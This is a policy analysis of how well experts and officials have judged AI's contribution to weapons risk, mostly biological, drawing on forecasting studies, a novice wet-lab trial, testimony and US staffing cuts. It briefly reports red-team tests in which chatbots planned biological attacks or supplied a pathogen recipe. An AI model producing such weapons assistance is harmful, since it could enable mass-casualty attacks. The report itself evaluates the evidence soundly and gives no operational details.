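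## How accurate have estimates of the risk been?

Most claims about AI and weapons are too vague to check, or concern events that may never happen. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches how well people make predictions, are useful exceptions. FRI asked specialists for numerical predictions about AI and biology, some of which could be checked within months. The specialists were wrong in both studies, in opposite directions. Both studies covered only biology, so they are a poor guide to how well people judge chemical or nuclear risks.

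### Forecasts of test scores

For its first study, published in July 2025, FRI questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. It asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change under 13 scenarios about what language models could do by early 2026.

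In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

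This mistake about timing also affects the risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI passes the threshold, and at 0.3 per cent overall, must think AI has at most a 20 per cent chance of passing it, because 20 per cent of 1.5 is already 0.3. The published figures are group medians, so this arithmetic need not fit any single expert. But the low baseline seems to have depended on expecting slow progress, and anyone who took the experts' answers literally in April 2025 would have had to raise their estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

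Specialists do not seem to have done that. When FRI surveyed a differently composed panel later that year, with a slightly broader definition of an epidemic, the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. Perhaps the second panel had never thought the test so important, or perhaps people are bad at predicting how they will react to news.

Events in 2028 will not show which figure was right. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7 per cent likely on the lower estimate and 98.5 per cent likely on the higher one, so it would barely favour either. Calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match how often things happen, can only be judged over many forecasts. But the intermediate predictions, such as when AI would match the virologists, can be checked.

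The experts also estimated how much protective measures would help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept the most advanced models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

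The 0.4 per cent estimate is encouraging, but it is an opinion about measures that nobody has tested against a real attacker. It also applies only if the whole package of measures is in place. Several companies publish capable models that anyone can download and modify, so officials who quote the estimate should first check how many of its conditions hold.

### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The second study concerned Active Site's trial, in which one group of novices attempted laboratory tasks with AI and another without it. Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of novices would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares them with the trial's result and with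 the assumptions Hong and colleagues made when planning it. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | With AI and internet | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2 times |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 times |
| Investigators' planning assumption | 19% | 40% | 2.1 times |
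| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

As a group, the forecasters predicted that AI would multiply a novice's chances by 2.25, but the observed ratio was slightly below one. The trial's confidence interval extends to 2.62, so it includes the prediction. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives a best estimate of between 0.69 and 2.4 times for the average novice, a range that also includes 2.25, though narrowly.

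The forecast for the AI group was more clearly wrong than the one for the internet-only group. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1 to 13 per cent, far below the predicted 27 per cent and below the superforecasters' 16 per cent. The forecast of 12 per cent for the internet-only group was too high but still within the plausible range of about 2 to 15 per cent. The trial therefore shows that forecasters expected too many novices to succeed with AI, but it is less clear whether they misjudged AI's relative effect.

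The virologists made the least accurate estimates of the success rates, though their estimate of the ratio was the closest. They thought that almost a third of novices would succeed with only the internet, which left less room for AI to help. People who do this work every day may forget how hard it is to learn. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that specialists had disagreed strongly about how well novices could do unaided, and he counts answering that question among the trial's main benefits.

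The superforecasters came closest on the success rates, but the groups were small and none of the differences FRI tested between them was statistically significant. When FRI repeatedly redrew its sample to see how much chance mattered, the groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the draws. FRI also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

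Superforecasters have not always done best on AI. In an earlier FRI tournament, they gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that then happened, while specialists gave 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page with machine-written summaries. People who generally expect little from AI will look accurate only when it does little. One accurate forecast of a laboratory trial is therefore a weak reason to prefer superforecasters' view of next year's models.

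### How the forecasters changed their minds

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

This change is small after such a large surprise, but it is defensible because Parry and colleagues counted accidental laboratory releases as well as deliberate attacks, and a novice's success with a chatbot has little bearing on accidents among professionals. Their definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, even with fewer than 100,000 deaths. It is therefore a misreading to quote 0.3 per cent as the yearly chance of a biological attack.

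FRI also asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. Their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent. If half the participants succeeded, the median rose to 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.25 per cent that the first study's experts gave if half of non-experts could make influenza. The forecasters evidently assumed that other obstacles would remain, including a lack of people who want to cause an outbreak.

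The forecasters' estimates also converged. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range, and in the second the range was notably narrower. FRI attributes this to the trial results and to the forecasters having seen one another's estimates. The published figures do not separate these two effects, so some of the convergence may reflect conformity rather than evidence.

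Forecasters who are accurate about near-term events may still disagree about more distant dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 their median estimate was 6 per cent by 2050, and individual estimates ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Human experts had given 2 per cent on a similar question a few months earlier. By September 2026 an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but a good record on settled questions is only limited evidence that forecasts of a catastrophe decades away are accurate.

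### Were test scores a bad guide?

The two studies suggest that people underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated what those scores meant in a laboratory. FRI used different panels, so the same people did not necessarily make both mistakes. The first error lowers the overall risk estimate and the second raises it, so a figure such as 0.3 per cent could be about right because the errors cancel out.

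One detail of the first study fits this reading. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.5 per cent if AI matched top virologists on a written test, but 1.25 per cent if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The second scenario sounds more dangerous, so the experts may have read too much into the test score. But the difference is small, and it could also be explained by the possibility that a model with that score might help with viruses worse than influenza.

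The contrast between computer-based and laboratory trials of novices supports the same conclusion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also lists a wet-lab trial by Anthropic, which had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped.

But the second error may have little to do with AI. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined predictions for 100 research projects and found that, on average, forecasters overestimate the effects of whatever is being tested. Expertise in the field did not make people more accurate, and higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy. FRI's forecasters may have overestimated the effect of AI partly because people tend to expect experiments to work.

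The most important later evidence comes from an analysis of the trial participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models, published in November 2026 by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It examined the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of materials and method that participants can make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the correct materials. Only 12 went on to succeed, so poor laboratory skills seemed to be the main obstacle.

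However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the notebooks that many people had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 of the original 56 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. The AI models had often given bad advice, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

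If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, the group's success rate on this task would have been about 32 per cent instead of 16, compared with 18 per cent for the internet-only group. This rough estimate is optimistic, because the people who found the right plan may also have been the most capable in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

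This evidence changes the lesson of the two forecasting studies, because it shows that test scores overstated the quality of the models' advice to novices as well as novices' ability to carry it out. Each new model can give better advice, but novices need practice to gain manual skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and warn security specialists not to rely on a lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They also work at SecureBio, and they draw on their own laboratory experience rather than a new trial.

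After learning the 2025 results, FRI's forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if newer models give much better advice. In that case, people who learned from the trial to disregard test scores would have made the same mistake as the first panel, which expected too little progress.

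New evidence from developers does not yet resolve this question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written exercise that compared how much the company's Beam model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, help novices. The company concluded that neither gives them material help with biological weapons. But the exercise had few participants, one outlier and no laboratory work, and comparing two models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection is in the early stages of wet-lab trials, which could provide better evidence.

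### The 2023 warning to the Senate

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned legislators of a substantial risk that AI could, within two to three years, "fill in all the missing pieces" needed for a biological weapon unless suitable protections were in place (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). His forecast put the critical period between July 2025 and July 2026.

Amodei's warning was right about the direction of progress. A model had matched a top team of virologists before the period began. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and by September 2026 it was treating Mythos 5.1 as over the lower of its two weapons thresholds. Both decisions support the warning, although Amodei runs the company that made them.

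The laboratory trial counts against the stronger part of his claim. It ran from June to August 2025 without the models' usual safety filters, so it came close to the unprotected situation he had described. AI still did not supply everything the novices lacked, even for the steps they could do on a computer. No one appears to have published a comparable trial of the models available in July 2026, when his three-year forecast period ended, so the forecast has not been tested directly.

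Misuse cases do not show whether estimates of the risk have been accurate. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that the users in Anthropic's five biology cases hid their countries. But those users were researchers, and Amodei's concern was that AI would greatly widen the range of people capable of a large attack.

Amodei's method helps explain why the timing is hard to judge. He measured progress by multiplying the number of chips used to train a model, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. His growth rates imply a combined increase of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Even a precise figure would not show how much better a novice would do in a laboratory. FRI's forecasters also had trouble predicting a person's performance from a model's capability.

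The condition about protections also makes the warning hard to disprove. Developers did add protections, so the absence of an attack does not show that Amodei was wrong. He used the warning mainly to argue for mandatory testing of new models, which required only that the risk be substantial. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but accepted that his concerns might prove unfounded.

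### What officials themselves believe

FRI questioned scientists, biosecurity researchers and experienced forecasters, so its results don't show what diplomats or legislators think. The claim that nonproliferation officials misjudge AI still rests on what trainers and experts assert.

Indirect evidence shows that some officials took the warning seriously. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials and private researchers, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and The Star reported alarm among senators of both parties at the hearing itself. These accounts do not show how likely the officials thought an attack was, or whether they noticed the conditions attached to the warning. By 2026 Amodei thought that AI's opportunities had replaced its risks as the motive for many political decisions, but that is also one interested person's impression.

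Officials may estimate risks at least as accurately as the experts who advise them. They depend on expert advice and may absorb its errors, but DellaVigna and Vivalt found no benefit from expertise in a field, and the virologists in FRI's study made the largest errors about success rates. A diplomat who admits to being unsure could therefore be more accurate than a confident adviser.

Researchers could use FRI's approach to measure officials' beliefs directly, by asking them to predict the results of the next laboratory trial and comparing their answers with those of experts. They would need separate questions about how AI works and which dangers deserve attention, because someone can do well on one subject and badly on another. With a random sample of 100 officials, they could estimate the share who hold a given belief to within about 10 percentage points. With 21 people, the number at Bajema's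 2024 workshop, the margin would be about 21 points, and people who sign up for a course on AI are not a random sample.

The scoring would have to allow for uncertainty in the evidence. For example, the trial's results are consistent with an official's estimate that mid-2025 AI doubled a novice's chances of completing the core tasks, but not with an estimate that a quarter of novices could complete them with that AI.

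## Why do policymakers and diplomats misjudge AI?

Nobody has surveyed officials' beliefs about AI and weapons, so the proposed causes of their mistakes are also unproven. But each cause can be checked against the errors Bajema describes. Many weapons specialists dismissed AI before ChatGPT, and the field then became preoccupied with chatbots. A good explanation should account for both errors and fit their timing.

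### Models change faster than institutions

AI companies release new models every few months, while a diplomatic posting lasts a few years and the parties to the NPT normally review the treaty every five years. Research is slow too. For example, the results of Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial appeared only the following year.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) warned in *Defense in Depth*, a report for the US State Department, that events could overtake an ordinary policy process before its results took effect. Their own project had the same problem. The department commissioned it in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report they delivered in February 2024 built its example of a regulatory regime around GPT-4, which was not public when they started.

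Bajema and Zarka think the difference in pace is a particular problem for nuclear experts, whose field moves slowly and who may become complacent about AI. That is consistent with people underestimating AI. But old information about an improving technology should make it look weaker than it is, so the difference in pace does not explain why people overestimate AI, unless they compensate by assuming that the next model will be able to do anything.

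Officials can also change their minds quickly. In the spring of 2026, a new generation of models proved able to break into computer networks, and the Trump administration embraced a kind of oversight it had rejected before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). ChatGPT had changed weapons specialists' minds just as quickly. Both groups reacted to something they could see for themselves, which suggests that the kind of evidence officials get matters as much as how often they get it.

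### The loss of government expertise

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) blame misjudgements of AI on an "experience vacuum" in the United States. They argue that the country has closed many of the offices and meetings where technical advisers used to correct speculation, and that nightmare scenarios have replaced their advice. Both have worked for many years on arms control or on defence against chemical and biological weapons.

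The cuts that Arnold and Mauroni list begin in 2013, when Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation programmes. In 2019 the Pentagon disbanded an advisory committee on threat reduction. A series of annual conferences where policy staff met technical staff lost momentum after a change of host in 2018 and ended after 2023. The recent cuts also include an FBI directorate, a centre at the National Defense University and an Air Force research centre.

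Other accounts confirm two of the main closures. The Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, reported that the office no longer exists and that its staff, money and tasks have gone to other parts of the department. He expects the work to lose influence because a civil-service coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary, but he thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as giving radiation detectors to the border agency that uses them. So some of the expertise has moved and may not be lost.

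That office was in trouble before President Trump returned to power. The Biden administration campaigned to save it in 2023, when its legal authorisation was about to expire (Government Executive, *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation*, 2023). The authorisation lapsed anyway, and by early 2024 the office had lost a tenth of its staff because of the uncertainty, according to Federal News Network.

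The other closure was the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which coordinated intelligence on these weapons. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called the centre redundant, because another group of analysts already followed the subject, and moved its main functions to other units. ODNI expected to save about $29 million a year. The U.S. Code section *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* still requires the president to establish such a centre.

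The White House lost staff as well. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a biosecurity team of up to 30 at the end of the Biden administration shrank until, at times, nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise. The former officials spoke anonymously, and some had worked for both administrations. A White House official did not address the staffing changes, but said the previous team's policy was inadequate despite the team's size.

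There is reason to doubt that lost expertise was the original cause. The White House team reached its full size under Biden, when Bajema saw people begin to put too much weight on the dangers of chatbots. Diplomats from most other countries never depended on these American offices. Many of the people who dismissed AI before 2022 were also weapons specialists, so more specialists would not necessarily have helped.

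The cuts could still make mistakes harder to correct, because a government with few specialists of its own is less able to check what a company tells it. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that OpenAI has held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

### Scenarios in place of data

Only a few dozen biological attacks have occurred worldwide since 1970, most of them fairly small, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Governments also keep much of what they know about weapons programmes secret. Arnold and Mauroni argue that secrecy can make analysis so abstract that almost any scenario seems plausible.

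Governments often use exercises where evidence is lacking. In the early 2000s, *Dark Winter* and *Atlantic Storm* simulated hidden smallpox outbreaks in the United States. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) notes that Tara O'Toole, the exercises' principal author, later became a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security and warned senators that biological weapons were becoming more accessible. The exercises tested the response to an outbreak, so they assumed a successful attack. They could reveal that a government was unprepared, but not how likely the attack was. Detailed scenarios also mislead because every added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told.

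Some of the data shortage is avoidable. The University of Maryland runs a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving violent non-state actors. The US government stopped funding it in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni report that the team still collects data but can no longer maintain the database.

Evidence about AI can be just as hard to examine. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that a chatbot he was testing for its developer had planned a biological attack in detail. He could not name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement, and the newspaper withheld the specifics in case they inspired someone. Both had good reasons, but readers learned only that an expert was alarmed and could not judge whether the plan would have worked. The newspaper also showed transcripts from other chatbots to seven specialists, one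 of whom called some of the ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch, but he worried about experienced users.

The lack of data can explain why officials both underestimate and overestimate the risks. An official who waits for real cases sees almost none and may dismiss the danger, while one who mostly hears scenarios may exaggerate it. Experts face the same shortage, and their forecasts about AI and biology have also been wrong in both directions. Published trials of what people can do with AI exist for biological risks but not for chemical or nuclear ones. If the lack of data were the main cause of misjudgment, officials should therefore judge biological risks better, but nobody has checked whether they do.

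### Messengers with interests

Almost everyone who briefs officials on this subject benefits from a particular view of the risk. An AI company that warns about its models also advertises how powerful they are, but it has an incentive to play down the risk when someone criticises a particular product. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all warned about biological misuse, but when The New York Times showed them its chat transcripts, they replied that these were not detailed enough to enable harm.

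Other sources of claims about AI risk have interests too. A US defence agency that counters weapons of mass destruction paid for Bajema and Zarka's study. Arnold and Mauroni, who have spent their careers in the field, want more attention for existing weapons and the specialists who know them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, while The Washington Post, which wrote the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, has a content partnership with the company. These interests don't show that anyone's claims are false.

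*Defense in Depth* shows how interests and evidence get mixed up. Its authors worked for Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives government employees technical briefings on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the company briefed the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which then invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and spent thirteen months speaking with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and elsewhere. *Defense in Depth* concludes that advanced AI is creating "weapons of mass destruction-like" risks and recommends that Congress ban the training of models above a certain size. It also recommends that the government invest heavily in teaching officials about AI, which was Gladstone's business.

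Mark Beall, one of the report's three authors, had left to found a political fundraising group on AI safety, which launched the day the report came out. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told VentureBeat that the group was entirely independent and that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". The report's most striking numbers were weak evidence. Staff at leading AI companies had privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent, KRDO reported. Gladstone described these estimates as informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, but this is little evidence against the estimates, since even the highest implied an 80 per cent chance that none would.

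The critics also had interests. William Falcon runs Lightning AI, which develops open-source AI, and the report suggested that publishing the inner workings of powerful models might become a crime. He complained that TIME had said open-source AI "will cause" an extinction-level event, when TIME had written that AI in general could cause one in the worst case.

Readers could also misjudge the report's official standing. TIME's headline correctly called it "Government-Commissioned", but the report's first page states that its views are not those of the US government. TIME asked what the bureau had decided about monitoring AI and received no answer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed ban. The report reached officials, but there is little sign that it misled them.

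A demonstration at the White House in 2023 may have had more influence. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a government building. The tubes held ingredients that someone could in principle assemble into a pandemic-causing agent, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. According to the paper, the demonstration showed officials how rapidly AI had "collapsed the barriers" to such weapons.

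The New York Times adds that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had questioned the chatbot and filled the tubes. An expert had therefore chosen the questions and could recognise a correct answer. Nobody compared the chatbot with an ordinary internet search and, rightly, nobody assembled the pieces. The demonstration was good evidence that a chatbot could give accurate instructions and that an expert could obtain the ingredients, but poor evidence that an amateur could make the virus. Two years later, novices with much better models were no more likely than other participants to complete the core tasks of Active Site's trial.

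Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, and Casagrande told senators in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) that his firm had been helping AI developers reduce biological misuse since February of that year. This work gave both men access and knowledge that few others had, as well as a professional interest in the problem.

The story has also lasted much longer than the model behind it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opened with it, and both TIME and The New York Times returned to it in 2026. An official who read all three could easily mistake one demonstration for a growing body of evidence.

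The interests of those who inform policymakers about AI help explain why alarm grew after 2022. They explain less of the earlier indifference, when AI companies were less prominent and had less to say about weapons. Hardly any source is disinterested, so officials can't simply ignore those with a stake. It is more useful to ask what a demonstration compared and whether someone with the opposite interest would accept the result.

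### Two fields that rarely share a vocabulary

Few people understand both machine learning and weapons programmes. Hersman and Nelson point out that AI companies lack classified intelligence about who wants weapons of mass destruction, while governments don't fully understand the models and lack data on how people use them. Each side therefore has to guess about part of the risk.

AI developers and weapons analysts also use the same words differently. To a developer, a "capability" may be a score on a test, whereas to an analyst it usually means that an organisation can make and use something. OpenAI rates a model "high" for biology if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". A diplomat might reasonably take "high" to mean that an attack is likely, but the category describes the model and doesn't estimate the probability of an attack.

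Policy language can be equally unclear. Arnold and Mauroni complain that US documents use "biothreat" for natural outbreaks as well as deliberate attacks, and that politicians have stretched "weapon of mass destruction" to include fentanyl. They think policymakers often know too little of the jargon to ask the right questions, and technical experts too little of the politics to supply the right data. Phrases such as "the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotech" then let both sides believe they agree.

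Institutions reinforce this division. The founders of Gladstone told TIME that officials at their early briefings agreed that AI was a serious risk but said it was another department's responsibility. The search for a responsible bureau lasted until late 2021. FAS similarly points out that governments organise themselves by sector, although the risks of AI cut across sectors.

This explanation fits both errors. A nuclear expert who doesn't understand AI may think it irrelevant, and an AI expert who doesn't understand weapons may think that having a recipe is most of the work. But a common vocabulary would not remove all the disagreement, since the specialists who commented on the chatbot transcripts had similar training and still differed about what an amateur could do.

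### Earlier alarms about synthetic biology and 3D printing

People in this field have had similar arguments about synthetic biology, which emerged around 2000 with the aim of making biology "easier to engineer". Many commentators feared that it would also make biological weapons easier to build. Rob Carlson, an early advocate, wrote in 2003 that home molecular laboratories were "not far off". A 2007 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute predicted that within ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to get it another way. China's delegation told other members of the Biological Weapons Convention that even some individuals could now make the Ebola and smallpox viruses.

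Jefferson and colleagues challenged this picture, drawing on years of taking part in scientific and policy meetings, a review of documents and a workshop with 23 specialists. They identified five "myths", including the ideas that synthetic biology was removing the need for skill and that terrorists want biological weapons mainly to cause mass casualties. They used "myth" to mean a misleading assumption that people repeated until speculation about the future sounded like a description of the present, not to deny that there was a threat.

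Their main evidence was that ordinary lab work was still hard. Students in an international competition to engineer organisms had help from experienced scientists but still had to repeat many failed experiments. Members of an amateur group in Manchester said it took weeks just to learn to use a pipette properly. The price of made-to-order DNA had fallen for years but more or less stopped falling after 2008.

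Jefferson and colleagues built on the work of Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes and found that tacit knowledge was a major barrier. Vogel also interviewed the scientists who had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, an experiment that many people saw as a recipe for terrorists. She found that one crucial step depended on craft skills missing from the published instructions.

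Jefferson and colleagues describe three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first could be written down but hasn't been. The second is bodily skill, such as a steady hand. The third belongs to a team whose members have learned to combine their expertise. AI is likely to affect these very differently. A model can explain an unwritten trick if it has learned enough from related cases, but it can't practise for the user or turn strangers into an experienced team. Evidence from Active Site's trial fits this distinction, since bad advice stopped many novices before manual skill mattered, and newer models give better advice.

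The major biological catastrophe that people feared from synthetic biology has not happened. But the absence of attacks could reflect a lack of intent as much as a lack of ability, and the technology has advanced since 2014. Companies now sell synthetic DNA directly to consumers, and private laboratories carry out parts of an experiment for customers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* still warns that the barriers are falling. The critics were right that amateurs would not soon be making viruses in their garages, but that does not mean they never could. Filippa Lentzos, one of those critics, later co-wrote the drug-discovery paper that drew attention to AI and chemical weapons.

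A similar debate about 3D printing began in the 2010s. Some nonproliferation specialists feared that a state could receive the design of a restricted part as a computer file and print it domestically, leaving no shipment for export controls to stop. No publicly known nuclear programme appears to have succeeded because of 3D printing. The concern was exaggerated, since a printer cannot supply fissile material, but it had some basis. The experts in the 2025 survey expected 3D printing to help with some less specialised parts.

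These two cases justify asking which practical obstacle a new technology would remove, but not assuming that AI will follow the same course. DNA prices levelled off for years, whereas AI was still improving quickly in 2026. Synthetic DNA and 3D printers mainly supply objects, which users still need to know how to use. AI supplies some of that knowledge and can help to operate the other technologies. Two earlier alarms are also a very small sample, and a biased one if people remember alarms that proved unfounded better than those that led to precautions.

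Promoters of synthetic biology often described its promise and danger together. Jefferson and colleagues noticed that the threat looked greatest when people made the most extreme claims about how easy the engineering would become. With AI, officials can likewise treat a warning and a sales pitch as two versions of the same claim about capability, and ask for the evidence behind it.

### Caution instead of ignorance

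Alarmed officials may understand the evidence and think that a small chance of catastrophe justifies early action, whereas the explanations so far assume that they have made a mistake. Harris and colleagues argue for a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes are extremely severe, nobody knows how likely they are, and some are irreversible.

Disagreement among experts makes this argument stronger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey of the people who predicted the laboratory trial's results, the middle half of estimates of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Suppose an official thinks the two ends of that range are equally credible. The average is about 0.5 per cent, which is half the higher estimate but 100 times the lower one. For an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people, that means about 500 expected deaths a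 year. The official doesn't have to believe the alarmed experts to act on their warning, because even a moderate chance that they are right accounts for most of the expected deaths.

Another reason for caution is that a company can't take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download, whereas a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. Waiting for proof may also use up the time available to prepare. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the worst fears were still some way off, and that this gave governments time to prepare. A cautious official could agree with her and still sound alarmed in a meeting.

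Specialists may sometimes mistake officials' caution for ignorance, which seriously challenges the idea of a knowledge gap. One way to tell the two apart is to ask officials how likely they think an event is before asking what they would do about it. A cautious official might give a low probability and still support expensive precautions. A misinformed one would give a probability that the evidence rules out, or could not say which weapon, user and AI system the estimate refers to.

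Caution doesn't explain the indifference before ChatGPT, though, or factual mistakes such as treating a computer-generated molecule as a finished weapon. The US government's recent behaviour doesn't look especially cautious either. The New York Times reports that federal budget requests for biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025, although the White House says it remains committed to the issue.

Even a cautious official has to choose between risks. Hersman and Nelson accept that AI has made pandemics easier to engineer, but think that companies and governments have focused too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. They fear that safety systems built around that case will miss chemical and explosive attacks, which could come first and serve as practice for something worse. Restricting what AI can do in biology could also delay new medicines. Always prioritizing the worst imaginable outcome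 doesn't help officials choose when several outcomes are terrible, and it doesn't account for how much a given measure would achieve.

Estimates still matter, because a wrong one can lead a government to choose the less effective measure. Suppose two threats would do equal harm, and a government can afford a measure against only one. The first threat has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and the measure against it would reduce that by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. The second has a 0.2 per cent chance, and the measure against it would reduce that by three-quarters, or 0.15 points. The second measure is better, even though the threat is less likely. But an official who wrongly believed that the first threat had a 2 per cent chance would expect the first measure to remove 0.2 points, and would choose it instead.

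Bajema and Zarka write that misjudging the threat could be catastrophic, but that overreaction can also be costly. Officials can rely less on precise estimates by choosing measures that work against several threats, which remain useful even if the officials have ranked the threats wrongly.

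## How does the confusion hold up practical measures?

Bajema's most serious claim is that the knowledge gap prevents practical solutions. Slow progress alone does not prove this, because governments were slow to act on dangerous technologies long before ChatGPT. The claim holds for a particular measure only if decision-makers would have advanced it faster if they had understood AI better.

Confusion could delay practical measures in at least three ways. Officials who see "AI and WMD" as one large, vague danger may call for vigilance without choosing an enforceable control. Officials who focus on the wrong danger may spend money and time on it and neglect a more serious one. And where experts disagree about the facts, a government that would rather not decide can ask for another study. This last kind of delay is hard to detect because governments rarely admit that they are stalling.

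### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Such screening is an obvious control on AI's misuse in biology, because someone with excellent advice from a chatbot still needs materials. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace screening back to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s, but for most of the next two decades companies could choose whether to use it, a slow start that confusion about AI can't explain.

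Worry about AI then sped up work on screening rules. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for them, and the White House science office, OSTP, published them six months later in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the US health department. A broad fear had led to a specific rule, which is the opposite of what one would expect if vagueness were holding up practical measures.

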